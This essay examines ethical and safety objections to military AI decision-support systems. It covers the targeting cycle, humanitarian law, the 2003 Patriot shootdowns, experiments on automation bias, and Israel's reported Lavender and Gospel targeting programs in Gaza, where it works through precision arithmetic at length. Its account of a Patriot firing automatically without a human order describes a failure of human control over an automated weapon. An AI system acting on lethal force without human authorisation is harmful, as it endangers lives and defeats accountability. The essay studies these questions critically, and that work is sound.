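# Ethical and safety objections to military AI decision support

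## What military decision support is and why people object to it

A military AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives information, predictions or recommendations to a person, who makes the decision. Armed forces use these systems to sift intelligence, plan supplies, forecast an enemy's movements and propose targets. Target proposals draw most of the criticism because an error there can get people killed.

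Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date military decision-support software to the 1970s, when it relied on hand-built decision trees. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always returns the same answer for the same figures. Newer systems find statistical patterns in large amounts of data, and their users often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang also distrust the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the person's role, when in many cases it seems to shrink it.

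### Software that advises and weapons that act

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon uses nearly the same definition, which the US Congressional Research Service (2026) notes depends mainly on the operator's role rather than on how advanced the weapon is. Some experts therefore count landmines as autonomous weapons. A sophisticated program that only ranks targets for an officer to consider falls outside the definition.

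*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares how errors in the two kinds of system lead to harm. If an autonomous weapon wrongly marks a person or object as a target, which is called a false positive, it attacks unless something stops it. With decision support, a false positive leads to harm only if someone believes the output and acts on it, so the risk depends heavily on whether that person can challenge or disregard it.

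A single machine can be either, depending on its mode. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target itself.

### Kinds of system

Wood and colleagues want critics to stop talking about military "AI" in general, because an objection to one kind of system often misses another.

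Image recognition software finds vehicles, weapons or buildings in pictures and video. It tends to err when the scene differs from its training data. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes tank detectors that were trained on winter or European scenes and then used in a desert. It adds that such software can report a wrong label with high confidence. Face recognition has the same weakness, and a false match singles out a particular person. Clearview AI, which offered its face recognition service to Ukraine, claims to have 10 billion images of faces.

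Other software scores everyone in a database on how closely their phone calls, contacts and changes of address resemble those of suspected fighters. Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza, is the best-known example. Resemblance is weak evidence, since a taxi driver may call the same people as a militant. The natural measure for such a system is precision, the share of people marked as targets who really are targets. If a system marks 1,000 people and 900 of them are fighters, its precision is 90 per cent and the other 100 are false positives. But calculating precision requires finding out, independently of the software, who the 1,000 people were.

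Data-fusion software combines satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted messages and social media posts into one picture. MetaConstellation, a platform from the American company Palantir, does this and can alert users when events match conditions they have set. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian organisation, warned in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that when several systems feed into one decision, an error in one of them can cascade through the whole process.

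Language models are AI systems, trained on text, that answer questions, summarise documents and draft plans. Their typical failure is hallucination, which means stating something false as fact. If a model writes a fluent summary of forty intelligence reports, readers cannot tell from the summary alone whether it invented any of the details.

### One target, from suspicion to assessment

Militaries find, verify, approve, attack and assess targets in a sequence of steps called the targeting cycle. A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff divides the cycle into six phases. Blanchard and Bruun condense several countries' versions into four phases and note that, in practice, staffs move back and forth between them.

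In a hypothetical case, rockets keep falling on a border town, and the defending army suspects that the enemy stores them in a warehouse beside a row of houses on the edge of a city.

The cycle begins with a commander's aim, which here is to stop the rocket fire. Blanchard and Bruun consider AI support for setting such goals more an aspiration than a reality, though computer wargames may influence a commander's thinking.

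Then the staff look for targets. Image recognition flags lorries that visit the warehouse at night. Data-fusion software links the lorries to an intercepted call and to the times of the launches, and adds the warehouse to a ranked list of proposed targets. An analyst has to find out what is in the building, because the lorries might carry rockets or flour. She can study the raw pictures, ask for a drone flight, and check the address against the no-strike list, which names places that forces must not attack. Or she can accept the ranking and move on.

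If the warehouse stays on the list, planners choose a weapon and a time to strike. Software can estimate the damage to the houses and show which aircraft are free. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software is unlikely to match weapons to targets reliably, and they would leave that job to experienced people. They argue that software is better suited to assigning aircraft to missions, since parcel companies already automate a similar problem every day.

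A commander approves or refuses the attack. After approval, software can pass on the order. The Maven Smart System, for example, is an American program that sends target information and firing orders to artillery units. Tracking software monitors the site, and someone has to call off the attack if, say, families start sheltering there.

After an attack, software compares new pictures of the target with earlier ones. People must judge whether the attack served its purpose and who died. If they record only that the building collapsed, a flour store mistaken for a rocket store can enter the files as a destroyed rocket store, and the next round of targeting starts from that mistake.

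By the time a commander approves a target, software may already have influenced which building people looked at and what evidence came with it. For this reason, Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, object to describing these systems as harmless aids. They argue that the software takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that it can displace people from legally significant decisions.

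### What the law asks, and what a human in the loop promises

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war, has no special rules for decision-support software, but its general rules apply to every attack the software helps plan. The ICRC's *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017) explains the basic rules, which bind all sides as customary law.

Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The warehouse counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. It would normally qualify if it held rockets, but would not if it held flour for the city. A person whose status remains in doubt is legally presumed to be a civilian.

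Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, even when the rockets are certainly there. Software can estimate how many people in the houses would die, and some armed forces already compute such estimates. But somebody still has to decide what ending the rocket fire is worth and whether the deaths would be excessive.

The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and spare civilians. In a strike on a warehouse, this could mean flying another drone over it, using a smaller bomb, attacking when the street is empty, or warning nearby residents if circumstances permit.

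The ICRC holds that these duties fall on people, so a human must determine whether an attack is lawful, with or without a computer's help. This explains the appeal of keeping a "human in the loop", which means that a person must approve an action before it goes ahead. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* contrasts this with a "human on the loop", who supervises a weapon that can act by itself, and criticizes writers for using the many terms for human control interchangeably.

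Human approval is supposed to catch the machine's errors and keep a person accountable for the result. A signature alone isn't enough for either purpose; the approver also needs time, evidence beyond the recommendation itself, and enough authority to refuse. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking even when other evidence contradicts it, makes approval less effective. According to the ICRC, this tendency is especially strong under stress and can turn the person who launches an attack into a "human rubber stamp".

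### The case for decision support

People working without such software also make terrible mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Large staffs and rigorous procedures have not ended such errors.

Some causes of mistaken strikes are mundane and fixable. American air planners have done much of their target coordination in spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters end up with different copies. If one team moves a building to the no-strike list while another works from yesterday's file, the second team may still bomb it. A shared, constantly updated database removes that danger without major advances in AI.

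Software can also help with the volume of data. Satellites, drones and sensors collect far more than analysts can review, and the unread material may include the only picture that shows children playing behind the warehouse. Software does not get tired. It can quickly show an air-defence crew which approaching objects might be a threat and which units could intercept them. It can also speed up planning. The American cycle for planned air attacks takes 72 hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that software could draw up some of its schedules in minutes. Staff could use the time saved to check the plan.

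Their most striking figure is that in 2022 a team of 20 in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The figure measures labour but not how often either group chose the wrong target.

Decision support tools could benefit civilians directly. The ICRC has warned about such tools, but it accepts that well-designed ones could track where civilians are, recognise protective emblems and help planners choose the weapon that would cause the least incidental harm. A defender of the technology can go further and argue that if the law demands every feasible precaution, and software makes more precautions feasible, an army that refuses the software should have to justify its refusal.

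This argument is serious, and objectors seldom deny that the benefits are possible, but they doubt that armies will achieve them. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* contrasts the promise of fewer errors and less civilian harm with reports from Gaza that suggest the opposite. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves say that the net effect on civilians will depend largely on how well the systems are implemented and overseen by humans. If an army uses the time it saves to carry out more attacks instead of more checks, it gains speed but civilians are no better protected.

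### Five objections

Critics differ in what they want done. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until armed forces meet a list of conditions, including that speed and scale stay within users' cognitive capacities. The ICRC asks for restrictions, testing and training, and would exclude some uses altogether, such as nuclear command. Their worries, and those of other critics, fall into five groups.

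1. Errors repeat at scale. A tired analyst who misreads a photograph makes one mistake, while a flaw in software can recur in every similar case. If the software also lets a force attack many more targets a day, even an unchanged error rate means many more wrongful deaths.

2. Human approval checks little. Automation bias, haste and the sheer number of recommendations can reduce the person in the loop to a signature, and false positives then pass straight through.

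3. Responsibility gets lost. The programmer never chose the target, the analyst trusted the program and the commander trusted the analyst. What remains is a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame because people and machines shared the control.

4. Speed feeds escalation, meaning moves by one side that raise the violence or the stakes of a conflict. When software shortens the time between warning and response, leaders have fewer chances to notice a false alarm or to talk to the other side.

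5. Power gathers in fewer hands. An operation that needs 2,000 people gives 2,000 people a chance to refuse or object, and one that needs 20 gives that chance to 20. Critics call this shift in the ability to use force a concentration of power.

A safety objection assumes that the system fails, while an ethical objection would hold even if it worked. Error at scale is a safety objection, and better data or testing could in principle address it. Weak checking is primarily a safety problem, because checks matter most when the output is wrong, but it is also an ethical one. Wood and colleagues worry that target recommendations let people offload the decision about who might live or die, and flawless recommendations would not remove that worry. Lost responsibility is mainly an ethical objection, because an accurate and lawful attack can still kill bystanders, and somebody should be able to answer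 for their deaths.

Escalation is a safety objection, but it is harder to classify because the software may not be at fault. During a crisis, two programs that each work as designed can still rush two governments into a war that neither wanted. Concentration of power is an ethical and political objection, and better engineering makes the problem worse because a commander needs fewer people as the software becomes more reliable.

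## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and experiments on trust in machine advice

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. In both cases, crews were supposed to be supervising the software. The software was simple by today's standards, but several inquiries examined the incidents, so they are a good test of the objection that human approval is a weak check on software.

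### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew on the ground was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them.

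The crew had one quick way to check whether the aircraft was friendly. Military aircraft carry an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) transponder, which answers an electronic query from friendly forces. The crew sent the query, got no answer and fired. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

The crew's IFF query added little as a check, because the software classified missiles partly by their failure to answer IFF and the query mostly repeated evidence it had already used. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a lost power supply, and no cockpit warning alerted the aircrew. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see which aircraft were flying where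 across the wider area.

The crew had about a minute to decide. (The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes, but that is the time from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft.) The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew who believed the display would have expected a missile to hit them if they waited.

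The board listed many contributory factors. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The rules of engagement did too little to protect friendly aircraft. In training, the crew had learned to fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. The board also faulted the transponder, the flight routes and the instructions to aircrew. US Central Command's investigators concluded the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

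### The F/A-18

Ten days later a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot returning to his carrier. There are two accounts of how it happened.

The first comes from John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and studied both shootdowns for the Army. In automatic mode, a Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), commanders wanted a second look at targets after the Tornado was shot down, so batteries put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor,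 searching for a missile that did not exist, homed in on White's jet.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the second account, which is Central Command's. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the command centre, which recorded the jet as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. Each report made the others seem more certain, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

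The extra human step did not save White in either account, but the accounts differ on whether anyone chose to fire. In Central Command's version, people chose to fire because they believed a false identification. In Hawley's, the Patriot fired without a human decision, acting as an autonomous weapon while the officer in charge thought that a launch still needed a human order. Hawley's project had access to the inquiry documents, which gives his version some weight, but the public record does not settle which version is correct.

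### Rare targets and trusting crews

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that Patriot batteries faced only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. Two wrong shots in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000. But American batteries engaged only 11 targets, so the two wrong shots were 18 per cent of the total, and precision was 82 per cent. When any system searches a large population for a few targets, even a tiny error rate can produce a large share of false positives.

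The Defense Science Board blamed poor IFF performance, which exercises had already revealed, and weak links between air-defence systems. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly.

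Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, notes that operational tests had already shown the Army that the software could misclassify aircraft, but operators' training never covered the problem. Crews learned routines by rote, and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own board of inquiry judged the weapon "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Hawley calls the operators' behaviour automation bias, but traces it to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

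### How a missile battery differs from a planning tool

It would be a mistake to apply all of this directly to software that proposes targets for planned attacks.

A Patriot crew has about a minute to decide, while the staff who plan an air attack may have days. The crew may also die if they reject the machine's advice and the missile is real, whereas an analyst who leaves a doubtful warehouse off the target list usually loses only a chance to strike it. The analyst can also look for evidence that the software never used, by ordering a new drone flight or calling someone who knows the street.

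Human review should therefore be easier in planning, but the extra time helps only if people use it to check. Reports from Gaza describe some checks that took 20 seconds, less time than the Patriot crew had before shooting down the Tornado. Verification also failed before the strike on a school at Minab in Iran.

In other respects planning tools are more dangerous. A battery reacts to objects that fly towards it, one at a time, while targeting software can search a whole city and return hundreds of names or buildings, many of them affected by the same flaw. The software's mistakes are also harder to discover. An air force knows within hours that one of its own jets is missing and investigates, but if planners bomb the wrong house, the people who know most about the mistake are dead or on the other side of the front line.

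### Reversing a decision to kill

The inquiries explain two disasters, but they cannot show how often people defer to a machine, because nobody holds an inquiry when a crew correctly overrules the machine. Experiments can count both how often people defer and how often they correctly overrule.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked volunteers to play a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol, and said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed, after which they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but its advice was actually random.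 Participants were never told whether their answers were right.

The first experiment had 135 undergraduates, and the second had 423 American adults online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent, worse than chance, in the second. The robot's appearance made little difference, as participants reversed 68 per cent of their answers when a humanoid that talked and gestured disagreed, and 65 per cent when a plain machine showed a different answer in a text box.

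The robot's agreement also had an effect, raising participants' confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale even though it carried no information. An officer who reports feeling surer after consulting the software may feel that way only because it agreed.

Some of the results are more reassuring. Participants deferred to the robot more often when they had initially been unsure or wrong. They were also more willing to abandon an "enemy" label than a "civilian" one, so the robot's advice stopped them from choosing a strike more easily than it led them to choose one.

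The task was also difficult because participants could no longer see the symbol in the photograph and could compare the robot's advice only with their memory. Someone who is barely half sure, and who has heard that the robot can process such images, isn't foolish to defer to it. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedure and that they tested no experts. They measured deference when people cannot check the advice. This finding is narrower than their title suggests, but it fits the situation of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado rather well.

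### Nine countries and one aircraft

In an earlier and much larger experiment, participants could check the advice against what they saw. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a preprint of an article published in 2024, reports a 2022 survey of about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy from features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten real ones. In most of the real rounds, they received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source had finished testing.

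Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after advice. Random advice on a two-way choice agrees with the first answer half the time, so the rate when the advice disagreed could be as high as 46 per cent. The 23 per cent figure may therefore exaggerate the gap with Holbrook's much higher figures.

The main finding was that people with a little background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to know where it fails. The differences are modest, and switching wasn't always a mistake, since half of the advice was correct. Still, the finding gives armies a reason to worry that a short familiarisation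 course could leave people overconfident in AI.

### Cadets, and good advice refused

Neither experiment tested soldiers. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), they compared the cadets with 702 members of the 2022 public sample who were of similar age and had attended university.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could verify the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the machine's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. When only the rounds with wrong advice are counted, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, adjusted for background and skill. The cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested, while testing made little difference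 to the public.

This is the best evidence here that expertise changes the effect, though it doesn't show which part of a cadet's education is responsible. The cadets knew more about AI, were better at the task in practice and took the survey three years after the public.

People can also err by rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure is probably too high. It is supposed to cover only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, four ninths of them with AI advice, makes about 524 rounds, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to include even rounds in which a cadet was already right and the machine agreed, so keeping a correct answer would count as rejecting correct advice. The comparison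 on wrong advice still holds, because the cadets were the more accurate group and so had more correct answers that wrong advice could change.

Refusing good advice can kill people. Kahn and colleagues write that when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. A campaign that taught operators only to distrust their software would make such a disaster more likely.

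Experiments with volunteers show the conditions under which people defer to machine advice, chiefly uncertainty and the lack of any means to check it, and I see no reason why these would not also apply to trained military staff. The percentages are a less reliable guide, because a cadet who fills in a 12-minute survey for a little course credit has no commander waiting for targets and no fear of dying.

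The Patriot crews faced both pressures, and their training had increased their trust in the machine. Trained staff can therefore perform better or worse than volunteers, depending on what they were taught.

Participants in all three studies also gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas targeting software usually makes its proposal first. The analyst then starts from that proposal, with no earlier judgement of her own to defend. For that reason alone, deference could be higher in practice than in the laboratory. Because the advice was scripted, the experiments also did not test how people respond to a language model's fluent arguments for its answer.

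### What a reviewer is worth

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors let 20 through, while reviewers who catch 30 per cent let 70 through. Both arrangements have a human in the loop and would look the same in a written description of the process.

Even the 30 per cent figure may overstate the second group's skill. A reviewer who rejected three in ten recommendations at random would also catch 30 per cent of the errors, while rejecting 270 good recommendations. One in ten of the approved targets would still be wrong, as before the review. To know whether reviewers help, an army has to count the good recommendations they reject as well as the bad ones.

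More accurate software doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors that get past reviewers. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If engineers halved the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent, but reviewers relaxed and caught 30 per cent of errors instead of 80, undetected errors would rise from 2 to 3.5 per cent of recommendations. Many errors can also get through when reviewers stay careful, if there are enough recommendations. At the original 10 per cent error rate, reviewers who caught 80 per cent of errors would still miss 100 in 5,000 recommendations.

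A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers look at the same screen, because they tend to miss the same errors. If two people each catch 80 per cent of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4 per cent of errors get past both. But in Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, two batteries and a command centre all accepted the same false missile detection, and each took the others' agreement as proof.

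### Training and interfaces

After 2003 the Army changed its training to include incidents like the two shootdowns, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. It also added oversight to the decisions before a launch. Hawley welcomed these changes but thought they were not enough. Courses had not become much longer, crews still moved on before they were proficient, and the old mistakes returned in tests whenever events did not follow the script. Hawley thinks an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and wants crews to train on hard cases and learn from experience when to trust the system.

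Interfaces can help by making people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such designs reduced overtrust. They suggest delaying the advice to allow time for deliberation, or showing it only on request. But in their own research, most participants deferred to the machine even though they had committed to an answer first. Pausing also helps little if people have nothing to examine. Kahn and colleagues cite research supporting designs that push users to verify outputs independently. That research also found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding.

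Keeping the launchers on standby was also a kind of remedy, and in Hawley's account it failed because "ready" had a different meaning in the software than it had for the officer. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis air-defence system, recommends consistent design and a clear explanation to existing users whenever an upgrade departs from it. This would cost less than more training, but it would not give a crew more than a minute to decide, or give an analyst a reason to doubt a list that her commander wants approved by evening.

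## Lavender and the Gospel: target recommendation in Gaza

On 7 October 2023 militants led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took some 240 hostages. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) then bombed Gaza far more heavily than in earlier wars, using software to propose many of the targets. Most of what the public knows about this software comes from anonymous soldiers, whose account the IDF disputes.

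### From phone records to a strike

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposed buildings and other structures as targets. RUSI, a British defence institute, explains in *Israel’s Targeting AI* that the IDF had created a targeting directorate so that it would not run short of targets in wartime. Hundreds of soldiers and analysts there combined drone footage, intercepted communications, open-source material and data on people's movements, and the Gospel reportedly turned the result into locations to attack. GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, puts the Gospel's output at up to 100 targets a day, where human analysts used to find around 50 a year. Both figures count all proposed targets, including any that were wrong.

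Lavender recommended people as targets. Abraham (2024) revealed the program in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It was meant to mark every suspected member of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group, down to the lowest ranks.

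The lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak reconstruct how Lavender works in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), drawing partly on press investigations. By their account, the IDF holds data on Gazans' phones, calls, payments, movements and family ties. Lavender compares each person's data with those of a few confirmed militants and gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Someone then sets a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target.

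Computer scientists call this positive-unlabelled learning, because the program has examples of confirmed fighters but none of confirmed civilians. Analysts could turn its score into a probability only if they knew what share of all fighters they had already confirmed.

Suppose the army has confirmed 3,000 fighters, and they make up 8 per cent of the people with a certain pattern of calls and movements. If Gaza has 30,000 fighters, the army has confirmed one in ten, so the real share of fighters among people with that pattern is about 80 per cent. If Gaza has 15,000, the army has confirmed one in five and the real share is 40 per cent. The program's data would be the same in both cases. The calculation also works only if confirmed fighters are typical of all fighters, and they may just be the ones who were careless with their phones.

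The training examples may have been wrong. According to Fortune (2024), they included civil defence workers, who rescue people from rubble and are normally civilians under the law. A program that learns from such examples will flag similar people even if it works as designed.

A third program, Where's Daddy, tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they entered their family homes. Abraham's sources said the army attacked people at home, usually at night, because they were easier to find there. The marked names then passed into the systems that coordinate and time attacks by aircraft, drones and artillery. Israel had already automated some of that planning with a program called Fire Factory. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute in Barcelona, says Israel first used it in combat during operations in Gaza in 2021.

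### What the officers said and what the army says

In the first weeks of the war, according to Abraham's sources, the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Officers could adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence. One said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising the bombing, just to make sure it was a man. This check could show that a fighter had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had sold it to a male neighbour. The officers also knew that about 10 per cent of the marks were errors, a figure that reportedly came from checking a sample.

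The IDF disputed this account in its reply to the Guardian, which had published the same testimony. The IDF denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. In an explanatory article, the IDF (2024) presents its tools as big-data processing of a kind that armed forces use worldwide.

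Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the two accounts partly agree. In both, a program gathers the data and a person approves the target. The accounts differ on how much analysis happens between those steps, and calling the program a "database" doesn't resolve this.

The army could probably have taken a serious look at each of the 37,000 names within the first two months of the war, but not if commanders wanted thousands of targets at once. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes an intelligence source who called checking every name properly "not feasible at all". At 20 seconds each, the checks would take one officer about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour each, 100 analysts working ten hours a day would need 37 days. The targeting directorate had hundreds of people, though they also had other work, and an hour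 would not resolve the hardest cases.

More testimony appeared in September 2026 in the documentary NAZA, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. In *‘NAZA’*, an article about the film, directors Abraham and Szor (2026) describe interviews with 24 soldiers over three years. The directors had already published some of this testimony in earlier investigations, so the soldiers' accounts are not independent confirmation of what the six officers said.

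In the film, however, one officer told Abraham and Szor of hundreds of cases in which he knew a family was at home, sometimes from the sound of a television or a crying baby, and cleared the bombing anyway. In many cases the intended target turned out to be somewhere else. Abraham and Szor conclude that the mass killing of civilians was intentional. If they are right, automation bias explains only part of what happened, because this officer had good information about the civilians and still approved the attacks.

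The IDF rejected the allegations on 11 September, saying that nobody could verify whether the anonymous speakers had served in the army and that only people select and approve strikes. In a longer rebuttal on 1 October, it said that the interviewees mostly knew the early intelligence stages, that other officers planned and approved strikes, and that it had reviewed hundreds of incidents afterwards (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*). The IDF also complained that the filmmakers never presented their allegations to it before release (Shapiro, 2026, *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*).

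An analyst who approves a name in 20 seconds early in the process may not know that a lawyer later spends an hour on the strike. But that review protects a wrongly identified man only if the lawyer checks who he is. If later reviewers accept the identification and examine only the bomb, the building and the neighbours, they won't catch the error. The IDF could do a lot to settle the matter by publishing how often later reviewers rejected a target because of mistaken identity.

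### What "90 per cent accurate" could mean

Suppose Gaza has 550,000 men, of whom 30,000 are fighters. These numbers and the error rates below are illustrative assumptions. Nobody has published Lavender's real error rates.

If a program correctly marks 90 per cent of 30,000 fighters and wrongly marks 1 per cent of 520,000 other men, its list has 27,000 fighters and 5,200 others, a precision of about 84 per cent. If it wrongly marks 5 per cent of the others, the list has 26,000 men who are not fighters, and precision falls to about 51 per cent. The drop is so large because there are about 17 other men for every fighter.

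"90 per cent accurate" can describe very different lists. It might mean precision, in which case 3,700 of the 37,000 marked people were not militants. It might mean that the program finds 90 per cent of fighters, which doesn't measure how many civilians it marks, since a program that marked every man in Gaza would find all the fighters. Or it might mean that the program classifies 90 per cent of all men correctly. A program that marked nobody would be almost 95 per cent accurate by that measure. A program that is right about 90 per cent of fighters and 90 per cent of other men would mark 27,000 fighters and 52,000 others, for a precision of 34 per cent.

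Abraham's sources seem to have meant precision, because they spoke of errors among the people whom Lavender marked. The figure still depends on what the checkers counted as an error. If they counted a civil defence worker on Hamas's payroll as a correct result, the share of marked people who were lawful targets was lower than 90 per cent. The checkers may also have relied on the same intelligence files that had caused the program's errors.

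The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 people on the list were fighters, it contained 33,300 fighters. But if Gaza had only 30,000, at most 81 per cent of the list could be correct. Perhaps Gaza had more fighters than that, the army defined "operative" broadly, or the error rate was higher than the sample suggested.

Sampling adds some uncertainty too. If the army checked 300 names and found 30 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for errors in the whole list would be about 2,400 to 5,000.

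Tracking adds chances for error. If 90 per cent of the people Lavender marks are fighters, 95 per cent of the phones still belong to the person in the file, and 80 per cent of targets are still at home when the bomb lands, then only 68 per cent of strikes would hit a fighter, assuming these errors are unrelated. The other 32 per cent may still kill whoever else is in the house.

### More targets from the same data

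An army that runs out of names can get more by lowering the threshold, without collecting new intelligence. The table continues the assumed example of 30,000 fighters and 520,000 other men.

| Threshold | Fighters marked | Others marked | Names on the list | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 18,000 | 1,040 | 19,040 | 95% |
| Middle | 27,000 | 5,200 | 32,200 | 84% |
| Low | 28,800 | 26,000 | 54,800 | 53% |

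Lowering the threshold from middle to low adds 22,600 names, of which only 1,800 (8 per cent) belong to fighters, even though 53 per cent of the whole list is still correct. An officer who remembers that "the system" passed a test at the high threshold would badly misjudge the added names. An army would have to test the added names separately each time it lowered the threshold.

One of Abraham's sources said that the number of targets kept changing with how the army defined a Hamas operative, and that a broader definition included police officers and civil defence workers.

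Pressure for more targets came from the highest level of government. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an essay for +972, Ben Daniel (2026) retells an account from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, in which the chief of staff told the cabinet two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000 and was told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had struck 15,000, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014 and about three times as many per day.

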